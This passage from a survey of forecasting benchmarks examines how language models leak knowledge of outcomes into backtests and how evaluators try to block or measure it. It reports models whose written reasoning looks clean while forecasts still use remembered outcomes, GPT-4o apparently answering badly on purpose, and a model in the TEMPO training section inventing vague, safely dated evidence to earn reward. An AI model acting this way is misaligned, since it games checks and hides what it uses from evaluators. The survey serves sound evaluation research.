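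Suppose that Reddit leans strongly towards one outcome in 100 markets and is right in 70 of them. A model that always follows Reddit would get 70% right. But if the probe drops the 30 markets in which Reddit was wrong, the same model gets 100%. The real bias must be much smaller, because the best model with archive access got only 72.8% right. Still, the selection favours models that use the archive over those that don't, and these are the two groups the test is meant to compare. A probe could avoid this by measuring only how much people discussed an event, without using the outcome.

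The search method is a smaller concern. The archive ranks posts with Qwen3-Embedding, an embedding model released in June 2025. Most as-of dates in HINDCAST are 31 January 2026, so the model cannot have learned about events after them. Later knowledge could affect its rankings, as it does Google's, only for markets with as-of dates before mid-2025. The same problem could arise in an extra experiment in which Ye and colleagues moved the as-of date back to a quarter of the way through each market's life.

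### WorldReasoner's gateway

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to news. The benchmark has 345 resolved questions and 14,141 collected articles. A component called the Temporal Gateway hides from the model every article dated on or after the as-of date, which is usually the midpoint between the question's start and its resolution. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 58.7% without search, 68.8% with search through the gateway, 74.7% when the as-of date was moved to one day before resolution, and 88.8% with the live web.

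The 20-point gap between the gateway and the live web reflects leaked outcomes, but also legitimate information from the second half of the period and sources missing from the collection. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what hindsight added.

The gateway relies on the date recorded for each article, so it would pass an article that the publisher had updated after that date but before Chi and colleagues collected it. It also works by whole days, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss leaks within a day. Separately, an agent that knew the outcomes gathered articles to explain them, and it had selected about 63% of the articles that the forecasting models cited. This may only mean that both found the most relevant articles, but if the agent's articles were added to the searchable collection, hindsight could have shaped what the models could read.

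The gateway cannot stop training leakage, so Chi and colleagues also drop every question that started before the model's cutoff. Without search, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all 120 questions right, but only 52.7% of the 55 that remained after this filter. It therefore got about 83% of the 65 dropped questions right.

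## Asking or training a model to ignore what it already knows

Even a perfect archive of old documents does not prevent training leakage. Evaluators who cannot wait for new questions have therefore tried telling the model to ignore what it knows, usually with an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023". If this worked, they could test even the newest models on every resolved question from the forecasting sites.

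### Telling the model the date

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore what they know when told to, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. 201 questions had resolved before April 2024, the earliest cutoff among the models, and 276 after January 2025, the latest. The models' training data could therefore include answers to the older questions but not the newer ones. Each model answered every question both directly and after writing out its reasoning, in each case with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

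If the instruction worked, a model would find the older questions as hard as the newer ones. Li and colleagues measure how far it moves the models in that direction:

share of gap closed = (older, with instruction − older, without) ÷ (newer, with instruction − older, without),

where each term is an average Brier score. The instruction closed 48% of the gap and left 52%. If a model scores 0.11 on the older questions without the instruction and 0.24 on the newer ones, closing 48% of the gap raises the first score only to about 0.17.

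The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars far more heavily. Once the instruction was in place, asking the models to reason in writing made little difference.

Three of the nine models were classed as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They had a larger remaining gap than the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064 for direct answers and 0.097 against 0.067 with written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the other six include two open models that OpenAI released as reasoning models.

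The models' written reasoning showed almost no sign of the problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o search it for references to events after the instructed date, and it found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked how likely it was that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that history suggested a chance of 10–20%, then answered 4%. The lower answer might well have come from knowing the outcome, but it might also have come from pessimism about a ceasefire.

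The design exaggerates the failure because even a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly should do somewhat better on the older questions. It would be forecasting from January 2023, when the older questions were at most about 15 months from resolving and the newer ones at least two years. Li and colleagues show that Metaculus forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but those people were forecasting in the first two weeks after each question opened rather than from a single date.

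### The same questions under two cutoffs

Li and colleagues also compare two models on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain a gap between them. The questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which they put at January 2025. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23, so DeepSeek's lead did not come from greater skill.

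Recency could explain part of DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.1, because DeepSeek was trained on several more months of news. Zhang and Stadie found that recency could make scores differ by up to 0.061 where leakage was impossible. That is nearly as large as the two models' 0.068 gap, although Zhang and Stadie tested other models and measured scores relative to the crowd's.

Li and colleagues reply that both models were tested on the questions at the same distance from resolution, one to three months. This does not answer the objection, because DeepSeek's training text ran through those months and GPT-5.1's stopped before them. Their stronger reply is that each model's score worsens sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, whereas the effect of recency should fade gradually. However, they plot quarterly averages, which can make a steep slope look like a jump.

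The comparison still shows that the instruction failed. Both the outcomes and the background news dated from after January 2023, so a model following the instruction would have used neither. How much of DeepSeek's advantage came from memorized answers remains unknown.

### How leakage changes with the task

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on four tasks that required answers as of a specified date.

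| Task | What the model must do | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Predict the price of a large technology company's shares a year ahead | A prediction within 3% of the real price |
| Question answering | Give the exact date of an unexpected event that happens after the as-of date | The correct date |
| Wikipedia | List facts about a topic that were known at the as-of date | A fact missing from the page at that time but present in the latest version |
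| Publications | List notable papers published before the as-of date | A paper that first appeared on or after that date |

The first two tasks use only items that the model knows when asked without any date restriction, since it cannot leak what it does not know. The leakage rate is the share of answers that contain at least one leak.

Telling GPT-4o not to use later information seemed to work very well on the stock task. To catch useless answers, Liu and colleagues also measured how far each prediction was from human analysts' forecasts.

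| Model | Leakage without instruction | Leakage with it | Distance from analysts without it | Distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 7.2% | 72 | 491 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 43.9% | 66 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 5.9% | 78 | 85 |

GPT-4o stopped giving the real price, but its answers were so far off that they were hardly forecasts. Gemini's low rate is more convincing because its predictions stayed about as close to the analysts' as before. Still, a model that remembers a price of $200 and answers $210 passes the 3% test while relying entirely on memory.

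The instruction did much less on some other tasks. When the as-of date was one week before the event, Gemini gave the correct date 97.4% of the time without the instruction and 97.7% with it. The instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 67.3% to 38.0%. Leakage was usually lower when the as-of date was a year before the event. Asking Gemini afterwards whether it had used later information, and to answer again if so, reduced its one-week rate to 20.0%. The test may contain errors. The example Liu and colleagues print is a question about when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, with an as-of date of 28 January 2012. The accident happened on 13 January, so the correct answer would not be a leak.

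No prompt brought the leak rate on the publications task below 38%. This rate overstates how often individual papers are too recent, because one late paper makes the whole list count as a leak. If a model lists six papers and each has a 25% chance of being too recent, 1 − 0.75⁶ = 82% of its lists will leak, the same as GPT-4o's rate without the instruction.

### Better-worded instructions

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction by having the model write one short sentence before it answers. The sentence either restates the model's assumed cutoff (Self-Recall) or lists relevant facts from before that date with their years (Question-Recall). Using Self-Recall and then Question-Recall generally worked best.

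The gains were largest on multiple-choice questions where an event after the cutoff affects the answer but the question does not mention that event. GPT-4o chose the answer that was correct before the event 50.5% of the time with an ordinary cutoff instruction and 66.4% with the two sentences. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 39.0% to 58.6%. Asking GPT-4o to "think step by step" instead lowered this rate to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later facts.

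They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before the event. Its success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the right answer was always "no", so a model that denied everything would score 100%. None of these tests scores forecasts. The results show that better wording makes a model act more consistently as if it doesn't know about later events, which is useful for role play but does not establish that its probabilities are free of later knowledge.

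### Removing names and dates

Another approach is to hide from the model which event it is looking at. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They then simulated buying shares after good news and selling them after bad news. Their program replaced the company's official name, and any close match to it, with "Blahblahblah" in each headline. It also replaced the names of up to 20 of the company's products, such as "Xbox" for Microsoft.

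Within GPT-3.5's training period, trades based on the anonymous headlines earned more than trades based on the originals, especially for large companies. Glasserman and Lin had expected the opposite, because the model might remember what the shares did next. They conclude that general knowledge about a company distracted the model from what the headline said. For example, a model that knows Google did well in 2019 may treat a neutral notice of an earnings date as good news. Their comparison measures only the net effect, so memory of share prices could still have helped, but less than distraction hurt. After the training period, the difference was no longer statistically significant overall.

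Name removal is often incomplete. In one headline about merger talks between AMD and Xilinx, the program hid AMD but left Xilinx, which reveals the other company. In another, it hid "Microsoft" but left "Halo Infinite". The program left about 22% of the headlines in the larger group of companies unchanged because they contained nothing it could match.

Numbers can identify a period too. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models perfectly recalled some economic values from before their cutoff but not later ones. A model that remembers the inflation series could work out the month from a few figures even if the evaluator removes the date.

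*Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models real economic data with either the real date or a false one. For data from November 2008, the models focused more on falling output with the real date and more on inflation with a false one. For May 2021, all the models forecast higher growth with the real date. Their written explanations did not mention any later events. The differences suggest that the models were using hindsight, but a date also carries legitimate information. A forecaster in November 2008 knew that banks were failing, which growth and inflation figures alone do not show.

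The main drawback of anonymizing text is the information it removes. A headline can still make sense without the company's name, but a question about whether Sweden will join NATO becomes a different question without its names. Anonymizing also keeps the model from using background from before the as-of date that a forecaster should use, so a lower score does not by itself prove that the original score was inflated.

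### Dating each claim and weighing it

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examine the reasons a model gives for its forecast. A language model splits the reasons into single factual claims and sorts them. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of Supreme Court justices, are safe. The outcome itself and its consequences always count as leaked. For the rest, the system finds when the information first became public, using a web search if the date the model gave looks doubtful. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the as-of date. If the only date in a claim is "2023", the system uses 31 December 2023.

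The system then measures how much each claim affected the forecast. It asks the model to forecast again from different subsets of the claims and calculates each claim's Shapley value, its average effect over every order in which the claims could be added. With φᵢ for the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ equal to 1 if the claim leaks and 0 if not, the leakage rate is

Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ ÷ Σ |φᵢ|.

It gives the share of the claims' total influence that came from leaked claims. Using absolute values ensures that claims that lowered the forecast also count.

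Suppose a model must say, as of 1 January 2023, whether a country will enter a recession that year. It gives three reasons: (A) the central bank raised interest rates sharply in 2022, (B) a survey in December 2022 found most economists expecting a recession, and (C) output shrank in the first two quarters of 2023. Only C leaks. The system gets these forecasts:

| Claims the model sees | Forecast |
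|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 62% |
| B | 56% |
| C | 86% |
| A and B | 68% |
| A and C | 92% |
| B and C | 92% |
| A, B and C | 98% |

Claim C adds 36 points when it comes first, 30 after A, 36 after B, and 30 after both. Of the six possible orders of the three claims, C is first in two, second after A in one, second after B in one, and last in two. Its Shapley value is the average over these orders, (2 × 36 + 30 + 36 + 2 × 30) ÷ 6 = 33 points. The same calculation gives 9 for A and 6 for B, and the three values add up to the full 48-point change. The leakage rate is 33 ÷ 48, or 69%, although C is the only one of the three claims that leaked.

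The number of subsets doubles with every claim, so for more than eight claims the system uses a sample of them. In a real case, a model had to predict, as of 1 September 2018, whether regulators would punish Elon Musk for tweeting about a buyout of Tesla. Three of its seven claims described the settlement and gave dates in late August, but a search showed that the settlement came on 29 September. A fourth stated the $20 million fine. The leakage rate was 46%.

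### TimeSPEC

Zhang and colleagues also use these checks in TimeSPEC, a system that produces forecasts. It searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. It then checks each claim in the draft, and if any contain leaked information, it searches again and writes a new draft, which it also checks. Finally, the model makes its forecast from a prompt that contains only the question, the claims that passed, and an instruction to use nothing else.

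The test used 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models. The table gives the leakage rate and the Brier score, converted from the paper's accuracy scale.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Model checks its own claims | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
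| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC kept most of search's benefit for Qwen and removed most of the leaked claims. On 827 control questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, the two methods without search had leakage rates below 1%, so the measure rarely flags leakage where there is none.

TimeSPEC can change individual forecasts. Kevin Durant signed a basketball contract worth about $41 million a year on 30 June 2019. Asked to forecast as of a week earlier, Qwen predicted this figure almost exactly when given only the date instruction, and the claim that most influenced its prediction was the contract itself. TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million. Zhang and colleagues call this an honest error, but Qwen's first answer also included a legitimate fact, that league rules capped such a player's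 salary at about $39.9 million. A forecaster who relied on the cap would have been within 3% of the right figure, so the filter seems to have removed useful evidence along with the leak.

In a case that is harder to interpret, Qwen had to rank five healthcare companies by their share returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a date before anyone knew about COVID-19. TimeSPEC's reasons contained no detectable leak, yet it ranked the vaccine maker Moderna first, citing the company's strong recovery in 2019. Moderna did come first, because of the pandemic. This may be luck, since a random ranking would put Moderna first one time in five, but a model that remembered the outcome and looked for acceptable reasons would produce the same answer.

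### Training the model to respect the date

TimeSPEC repeats its checks for every question, whereas *TEMPO* trains the model to use only evidence from before the as-of date. For each training question, the model writes 12 answers, each with a list of dated evidence. A second model corrects any implausible dates, and a program counts the claims dated too late.

The reward has two stages. If any of the 12 answers contains a leak, all 12 are graded only on leakage, and each one's main reward is exp(−0.5 × number of leaked claims). An answer with no leaks gets 1, one with a single leak gets 0.61 and one with two gets 0.37. If all 12 are clean, the reward instead depends on how close each forecast came to the real outcome, and it also rises if the answer cites its evidence, gives enough of it and explains its reasoning at reasonable length.

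*TEMPO* trained two Qwen models to rank stocks and predict athletes' salaries and court decisions. It measured leakage as the simple proportion of claims that used information from after the allowed date, and performance on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives results on events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, without this training.

| Task and model | Leakage before and after training | Performance before and after training | Untrained, unseen events |
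|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, Qwen3-30B | 5.4%, 2.5% | 0.584, 0.625 | 0.476 |
| Shares, Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7%, 2.4% | 0.690, 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Salaries, Qwen3-30B | 8.1%, 3.7% | 0.607, 0.658 | 0.454 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5-35B | 11.9%, 1.7% | 0.558, 0.631 | 0.549 |
| Courts, Qwen3-30B | 2.2%, 0.7% | 0.757, 0.804 | 0.707 |
| Courts, Qwen3.5-35B | 2.1%, 0.6% | 0.675, 0.741 | 0.647 |

Leakage fell in every case, and the trained model needs no search or extra checks when it answers. The developers take its lead over the results in the last column as evidence of real forecasting from legitimate information. But on ranking shares, where a random order averages 0.5, the untrained models were at chance on new events, while the trained ones scored about 0.63 on the months when the pandemic hit. Hidden memory would produce this pattern, but a sound preference for sturdy companies in a crash might too. The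 new events also covered only February and March 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence for either explanation.

The second-stage reward is a reason for suspicion, because an answer that silently uses a remembered outcome and cites old evidence earns more than an honest answer that turns out wrong. In an early version of the training, the model was inventing vague evidence with safe dates within 50 steps. The final version requires more evidence and better citation, but the checker still checks the dates of claims, not whether they are true, and it counts undated claims as free of leakage. In one example, the untrained model wrote that Occidental Petroleum's revenue fell 14% in the third quarter of 2019, and the trained model wrote that it rose 10%. Both figures passed the date check, though at least one is wrong.

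### Why clean reasons are not enough

Claim-level checks, TimeSPEC and *TEMPO* all judge what the model writes. Li and colleagues found that models could write reasoning with almost no trace of later events and still forecast the older questions much better than the newer ones. Any method that inspects only the text can miss this kind of leakage.

The Shapley calculation has the same problem, because the model that forecasts from subsets of the claims still has its memory. Suppose that in the recession example the model remembers the outcome and answers 95% before it sees any claim. The three claims can then move the forecast by only three points, and the leakage rate describes how those three points divide between them. The 45 points that came from memory are in neither the numerator nor the denominator, and the rate is zero if the model omits claim C.

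TimeSPEC's last step is more restrictive because the model never sees a leaked claim there. But it enforces the restriction with a prompt, the same kind of instruction that closed only 48% of the gap in Li and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the later knowledge is blocked but remains in the model's parameters. Their results do not show how well the prompt blocks it. Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score stayed between 0.158 and 0.161 under all four methods, while its leakage rate ranged from 0.8% to 4.7%. Either the leaked claims hardly affected Claude's predictions, or Claude could use the information in them without writing them down.

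### What would count as a proper test

A proper test would compare the model's forecasts with those of a model that does not know the outcomes, rather than with random guessing. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked them about past economic growth. Models trained solely on earlier text, which could not know the answers, still reached an AUC of up to 0.64. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. These models did better than chance by using general expectations about dates and eras. A method that pushed an informed model down to 0.5 would therefore have removed legitimate knowledge too.

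An evaluator could test such a method on two copies of an open model by training only one of them on reports of how a set of recent events turned out, then applying the method to that informed copy. If the method works, the informed copy should give nearly the same probability as the uninformed one on each question. Comparing only average scores would not be enough, because an informed model that answers badly on purpose, as GPT-4o seemed to do with share prices, can match the uninformed model's average score without forecasting.

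An evaluator can test a closed model on events that seemed unlikely at the time. Suppose the crowd gave each of several hundred events about a 10% chance on the as-of date, and some of them happened. A model that isn't using later knowledge should find it hard to tell which ones. Some of its success may be skill, so the evaluator should repeat the test on events after the model's cutoff. If the model is much better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't in the older set, that points to leakage, though recency could also contribute.

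Either test needs many questions. With the standard deviation of 0.2 assumed earlier for differences in squared error, showing that two sets of forecasts differ by less than about 0.02 takes nearly 400 independent questions. Arunkumar and colleagues found that all their estimates of the advantage from hindsight in forecasts of American output were too small for their comparison to detect, because so few economic observations exist. A test that small cannot show whether a method prevents leakage. None of the studies of TimeSPEC, *TEMPO* or the recall prompts compared an informed model with an uninformed copy of itself.

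## Training models only on text from before a date

A model cannot recall an outcome that never appeared in its training text. Some researchers therefore train their own models on text from before a set date, usually one model per year, and test each backtest question on the latest model whose training text predates it. This method does not rely on a model following an instruction to ignore later events, but the cost of training keeps the models small.

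In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained an early series of twelve models, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. For the training text, they rebuilt Wikipedia as it stood on 31 December of each year and added dated news articles. They kept news at 60% of the text in every year so that the models would differ only in what new information they contained.

They also tested a method that takes less compute, training their 2022 model further on a billion tokens of text from an earlier year. They then measured its perplexity on the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Perplexity was still unrealistically low for the names two years before the leaders took office, and for "COVID-19" before the pandemic. Further training on old text does not erase later knowledge, so a model without that knowledge has to be trained only on old text from the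 start.

Later families are larger, and one of them goes back to 1999.

| Family | Cutoffs | Parameters | Training text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | 2011–2022 | 117 million | 2.5 billion per model |
| ChronoGPT | 1999–2024 | 124 million, later about 1.55 billion | 7 billion from before 2000, then 65 billion more |
| Point-in-time (PIT) | 2013–2024 | 1.5 billion and 4 billion | Up to 1 trillion |
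| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion per model |

He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* by training a model on text from before 2000, then continuing with each later year's text in turn and saving a copy after each year. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, produced all the 4-billion-parameter PIT models in one such run, which took about 28,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). This saves compute, but the later copies have also had more training, so they may be better for reasons unrelated to their dates. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, avoided this problem by training every model from scratch on the same amount of text, at about 2,000 GPU-hours each.

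### Dating the text and the instructions

DatedGPT's developers sort web pages by the date Common Crawl collected them. A page collected in 2015 may have been online since the 1990s, but it cannot contain anything written after 2015. A publication date doesn't guarantee this, because publishers revise pages after publishing them.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) warns that scanned documents sometimes carry the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model that still showed signs of later knowledge after extensive filtering. The model's largest source dates some journals by the year the series began, so a 1930 volume of a journal founded in 1900 could pass the filter.

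Post-training can also let in later facts, because most of the example instructions and answers that developers use for it are recent, and modern language models wrote many of them. For ChronoGPT, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check examples for anything that was unknown or unimportant before 2000, and kept only the roughly 425,000 that it passed with full confidence. They used this set for every model, and suspect that it made those with later cutoffs write in a more dated style. Kelly and colleagues used a model to remove examples containing facts that could go out of date, which left about 89% of them.

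DatedGPT's developers wrote new examples for each year instead. A modern model turned pages from that year into about 60,000 questions and answers, and a program rejected any that used words from outside the source page, apart from connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This makes it hard for later facts to enter the examples. Modern models still chose the pages and the questions, so later ideas of what matters could have influenced the examples, though probably only slightly.

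### Checking that the boundary holds

One way to check for leakage is to ask a model about events after its cutoff. He et al. gave each ChronoGPT model a list of American presidents and asked it for the next name. They also had it complete sentences about major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The models were right on 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events from before their cutoffs, and got none of the later ones right.

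This check would catch a large leak but could miss a small one. The models with 2015 and 2016 cutoffs answered George W. Bush for the 2008 election, although their training text covered most of Barack Obama's presidency, so a few misdated pages about 2020 might not affect their answers either. A correct answer also doesn't prove there was a leak. The 2020 version of ChronoBERT, a sister model that fills in missing words, named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2024 election, but it was probably just repeating the name of a recent president.

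Yan and colleagues used perplexity, as Cheng and colleagues had done to date other models' knowledge, to measure how well each DatedGPT model predicted headlines about listed companies from every quarter between 2013 and 2024. For the 2020 model, perplexity turned upward around 2020 and kept rising. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a report on a classical Chinese model with a fixed cutoff, notes that such a rise needs comparison with a control model, because later text may be harder for any model to predict. The twelve DatedGPT models serve as controls for one another because they were all tested on the same headlines. Yan and colleagues report that the turning point shifts with each model's cutoff, a pattern that harder headlines could not produce.

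The method is less reliable on other models and texts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) lists a perplexity-based cutoff estimate of September 2018 for OLMo2-7B, more than five years before the model's actual cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues found that Federal Reserve documents from before a ChronoGPT model's cutoff usually scored as less familiar to the model than later ones, because the bank's language had changed over the decades.

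### What later text added to DatedGPT's predictions

A series of models with successive cutoff dates lets researchers run the same backtest with and without hindsight. Yan and colleagues had models label 61,290 headlines about individual companies from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. In the version without hindsight, the previous year's model labelled each year's headlines, so the 2018 model labelled those from 2019. In the other version, the 2024 model labelled them all. Its training text may have included what later happened to a company, which could have affected how it labelled an ambiguous headline.

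They scored the labels in two ways. The first is how much the next day's return rises, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), when the label signal rises by one standard deviation, after adjusting for each company's and each day's average. The second is the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that buys shares with good news and bets against those with bad news every day. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns, both on a yearly basis, so a strategy that earns 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has a ratio of 1.

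| Model | Return, previous year's model | Return, 2024 model | Sharpe ratio, previous year's model | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-trained | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-trained | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-trained | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

DatedGPT gained 17% on the first measure and 14% on the second, so most of its apparent skill remained without later text. ChronoGPT's two measures moved in opposite directions, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its weak overall performance.

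Hindsight may not explain the whole gain. The 2024 model was slightly better at general language tests than the 2013 one, averaging 41.8 against 39.4. Yan and colleagues doubt that better training data explains the result, because every DatedGPT model had the same amount of text and PIT's clean results were stable after 2014. But the 2018 model also lacks background that was public when a headline appeared in December 2019. The 2024 model may have that background, so part of the gain may come from legitimate information. A larger model, however, would remember more outcomes, so it could gain more from hindsight.

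A second test gives a larger figure. Yan and colleagues split the 2024 model's labels into the labels from the previous year's model and the difference between the two sets. The difference predicted returns by itself, at 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. Two models that read headlines equally well but make different mistakes would also produce a premium in this test, because whichever model's labels were added second would add information to the first's. The test therefore does not show that 26.4 of the 33.0 points came from hindsight. Comparing two DatedGPT models with the same cutoff but different random starting points would show how much of the premium comes from such differences.

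Studies that use the models differently have found little or no gain from later text. One, by He and colleagues, converted headlines into lists of numbers and trained a separate statistical model to predict returns from them. ChronoBERT reached a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. Llama 3.1, a much larger model with later knowledge, reached 4.90, but the difference was not statistically significant. With a similar method, Kelly and colleagues found that their instruction-trained PIT models did better when they had not seen later text. They suggest that learning to predict future words need not help a model predict returns. The effect of hindsight therefore depends on how the evaluator uses the model, as well as on its training text.

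### What dated models cannot replace

Date-limited models are far weaker than current ones. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 2024 DatedGPT model scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. PIT-4B averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, a similar-sized model without a date limit. Kelly and colleagues attribute much of the gap to scale, but old text is also scarce. ChronoGPT's developers found only 7 billion tokens of suitable text from before 2000.

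Yearly cutoffs are also coarse. A question with an as-of date of 1 November 2023 has to be put to the model whose training text ends in December 2022, and that model lacks ten months of news that a forecaster would have had. A closer match would require more models or more saved copies.

A small model trained only on earlier text also cannot show how much hindsight inflated a particular large model's score. In another headline test, He and colleagues reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for ChronoGPT, 1.53 for Qwen-1.5-1.8B and 1.76 for Llama 3.2 3B. They conclude that at least 54% of Llama 3.2 3B's result (0.95 ÷ 1.76) would survive without leakage. The comparison cannot show whether the rest came from hindsight or from greater ability. Llama 3.2 1B, which was also trained on later text, had a ratio of only 0.38.

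### Correcting a large model as it writes

Merchant and Levy proposed a way to keep the large model and correct its output instead, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs* (2025). Before a model writes each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The method adds two small models. One trains on the material to forget and the other on the material to keep. The corrected score is

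large model's logit + α × (keep model's logit − forget model's logit),

where α sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability by (keep ÷ forget)^α and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the models are asked which company Pfizer might buy in 2016, the year it bought Medivation. The large model gives Medivation 60% and another company 40%. The forget model, which was trained on text about the deal, gives them 80% and 20%, and the keep model gives them 40% and 60%. With α = 1, Medivation gets 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.3 and the other company gets 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 1.2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers Medivation's probability from 60% to 20%.

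Merchant and Levy tested this on Gemma 3 27B using two 4-billion-parameter models, which add about 30% to the computation. They chose 41 large takeovers that Gemma remembered, set each prompt at the end of the year before the deal, and asked which companies the buyer might consider. The correction significantly reduced how often Gemma named the real target, while its MMLU score fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%. A variant that bans the tokens on which the two small models differ most lowered the score to 75.1%.

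The takeover test was easier than a real backtest. Merchant and Levy knew which deals to remove, and they excluded those the small model had already memorized well, because training it on them would change little. An evaluator would need to remove knowledge of everything that happened after the as-of date, including events nobody thought to list. Their other financial test reduced Gemma's reliance on old airline results from 2014 to 2016, so it did not test the removal of later knowledge. The small models must also use the same answer format as the large one, or the differences between the small models become noise. The method also needs the large model's logits, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide in full.

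In a fuller study, *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) compared corrected models with models retrained without the unwanted material. The retrained models approximate the uninformed copies that the tests of prompts and filters lacked. The corrected models came close to the retrained ones on TOFU, a benchmark of complex questions. The 2025 paper had also reported good results with small models that only count three-word sequences, but these failed almost entirely on TOFU. Merchant and Levy also trained a single model to imitate the corrected output, which avoids running three models at once.

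Neither benchmark in the 2026 study scores forecasts, and Merchant and Levy warn that too strong a correction would distort forecasts. If forecasters before the 2008 financial crisis put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that has forgotten too much would give a lower probability and look like a worse forecaster than it is.

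## Measuring how much leakage raised a score

When evaluators cannot prevent leakage, they can try to measure it and correct the score. If leakage improved a model's Brier score by 0.03, adding 0.03 back gives the score the model would have received without leakage. The size of the improvement, which Zhang and Stadie call the inflation, is difficult to estimate.

Most evaluators start by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on questions from after their cutoffs, and this check wrongly flagged four of them for leakage, with gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. Each model answered between 332 and 767 market questions from ForecastBench.

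The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest span of questions. When Zhang and Stadie gave all five models the same questions, from March to July 2026, no gap exceeded 0.017 and none was statistically significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The gaps therefore depended on the length of the period the questions covered, as one would expect if recency caused them.

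Zhang and Stadie also take this result as evidence that the reported cutoffs are accurate, but it is weak evidence because the shared period began well over a year after GPT-5's reported cutoff of September 2024. If GPT-5's training data had run a few months past that date, the leak would have affected the full set of questions but not the shared ones. Qian and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that GPT-5's knowledge of dated financial facts ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches the reported cutoff.

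### Why more questions do not help

Let m be the Brier score that the evaluator measures on questions from before the cutoff, and m₀ the score the same model would have got using only legitimate information. The inflation is

B = m₀ − m.

The evaluator can measure m but never observes m₀. The score from after the cutoff, where leakage is impossible, can replace m₀ only if the model would have done equally well in both periods without leakage, and recency is a reason to expect that it would not.

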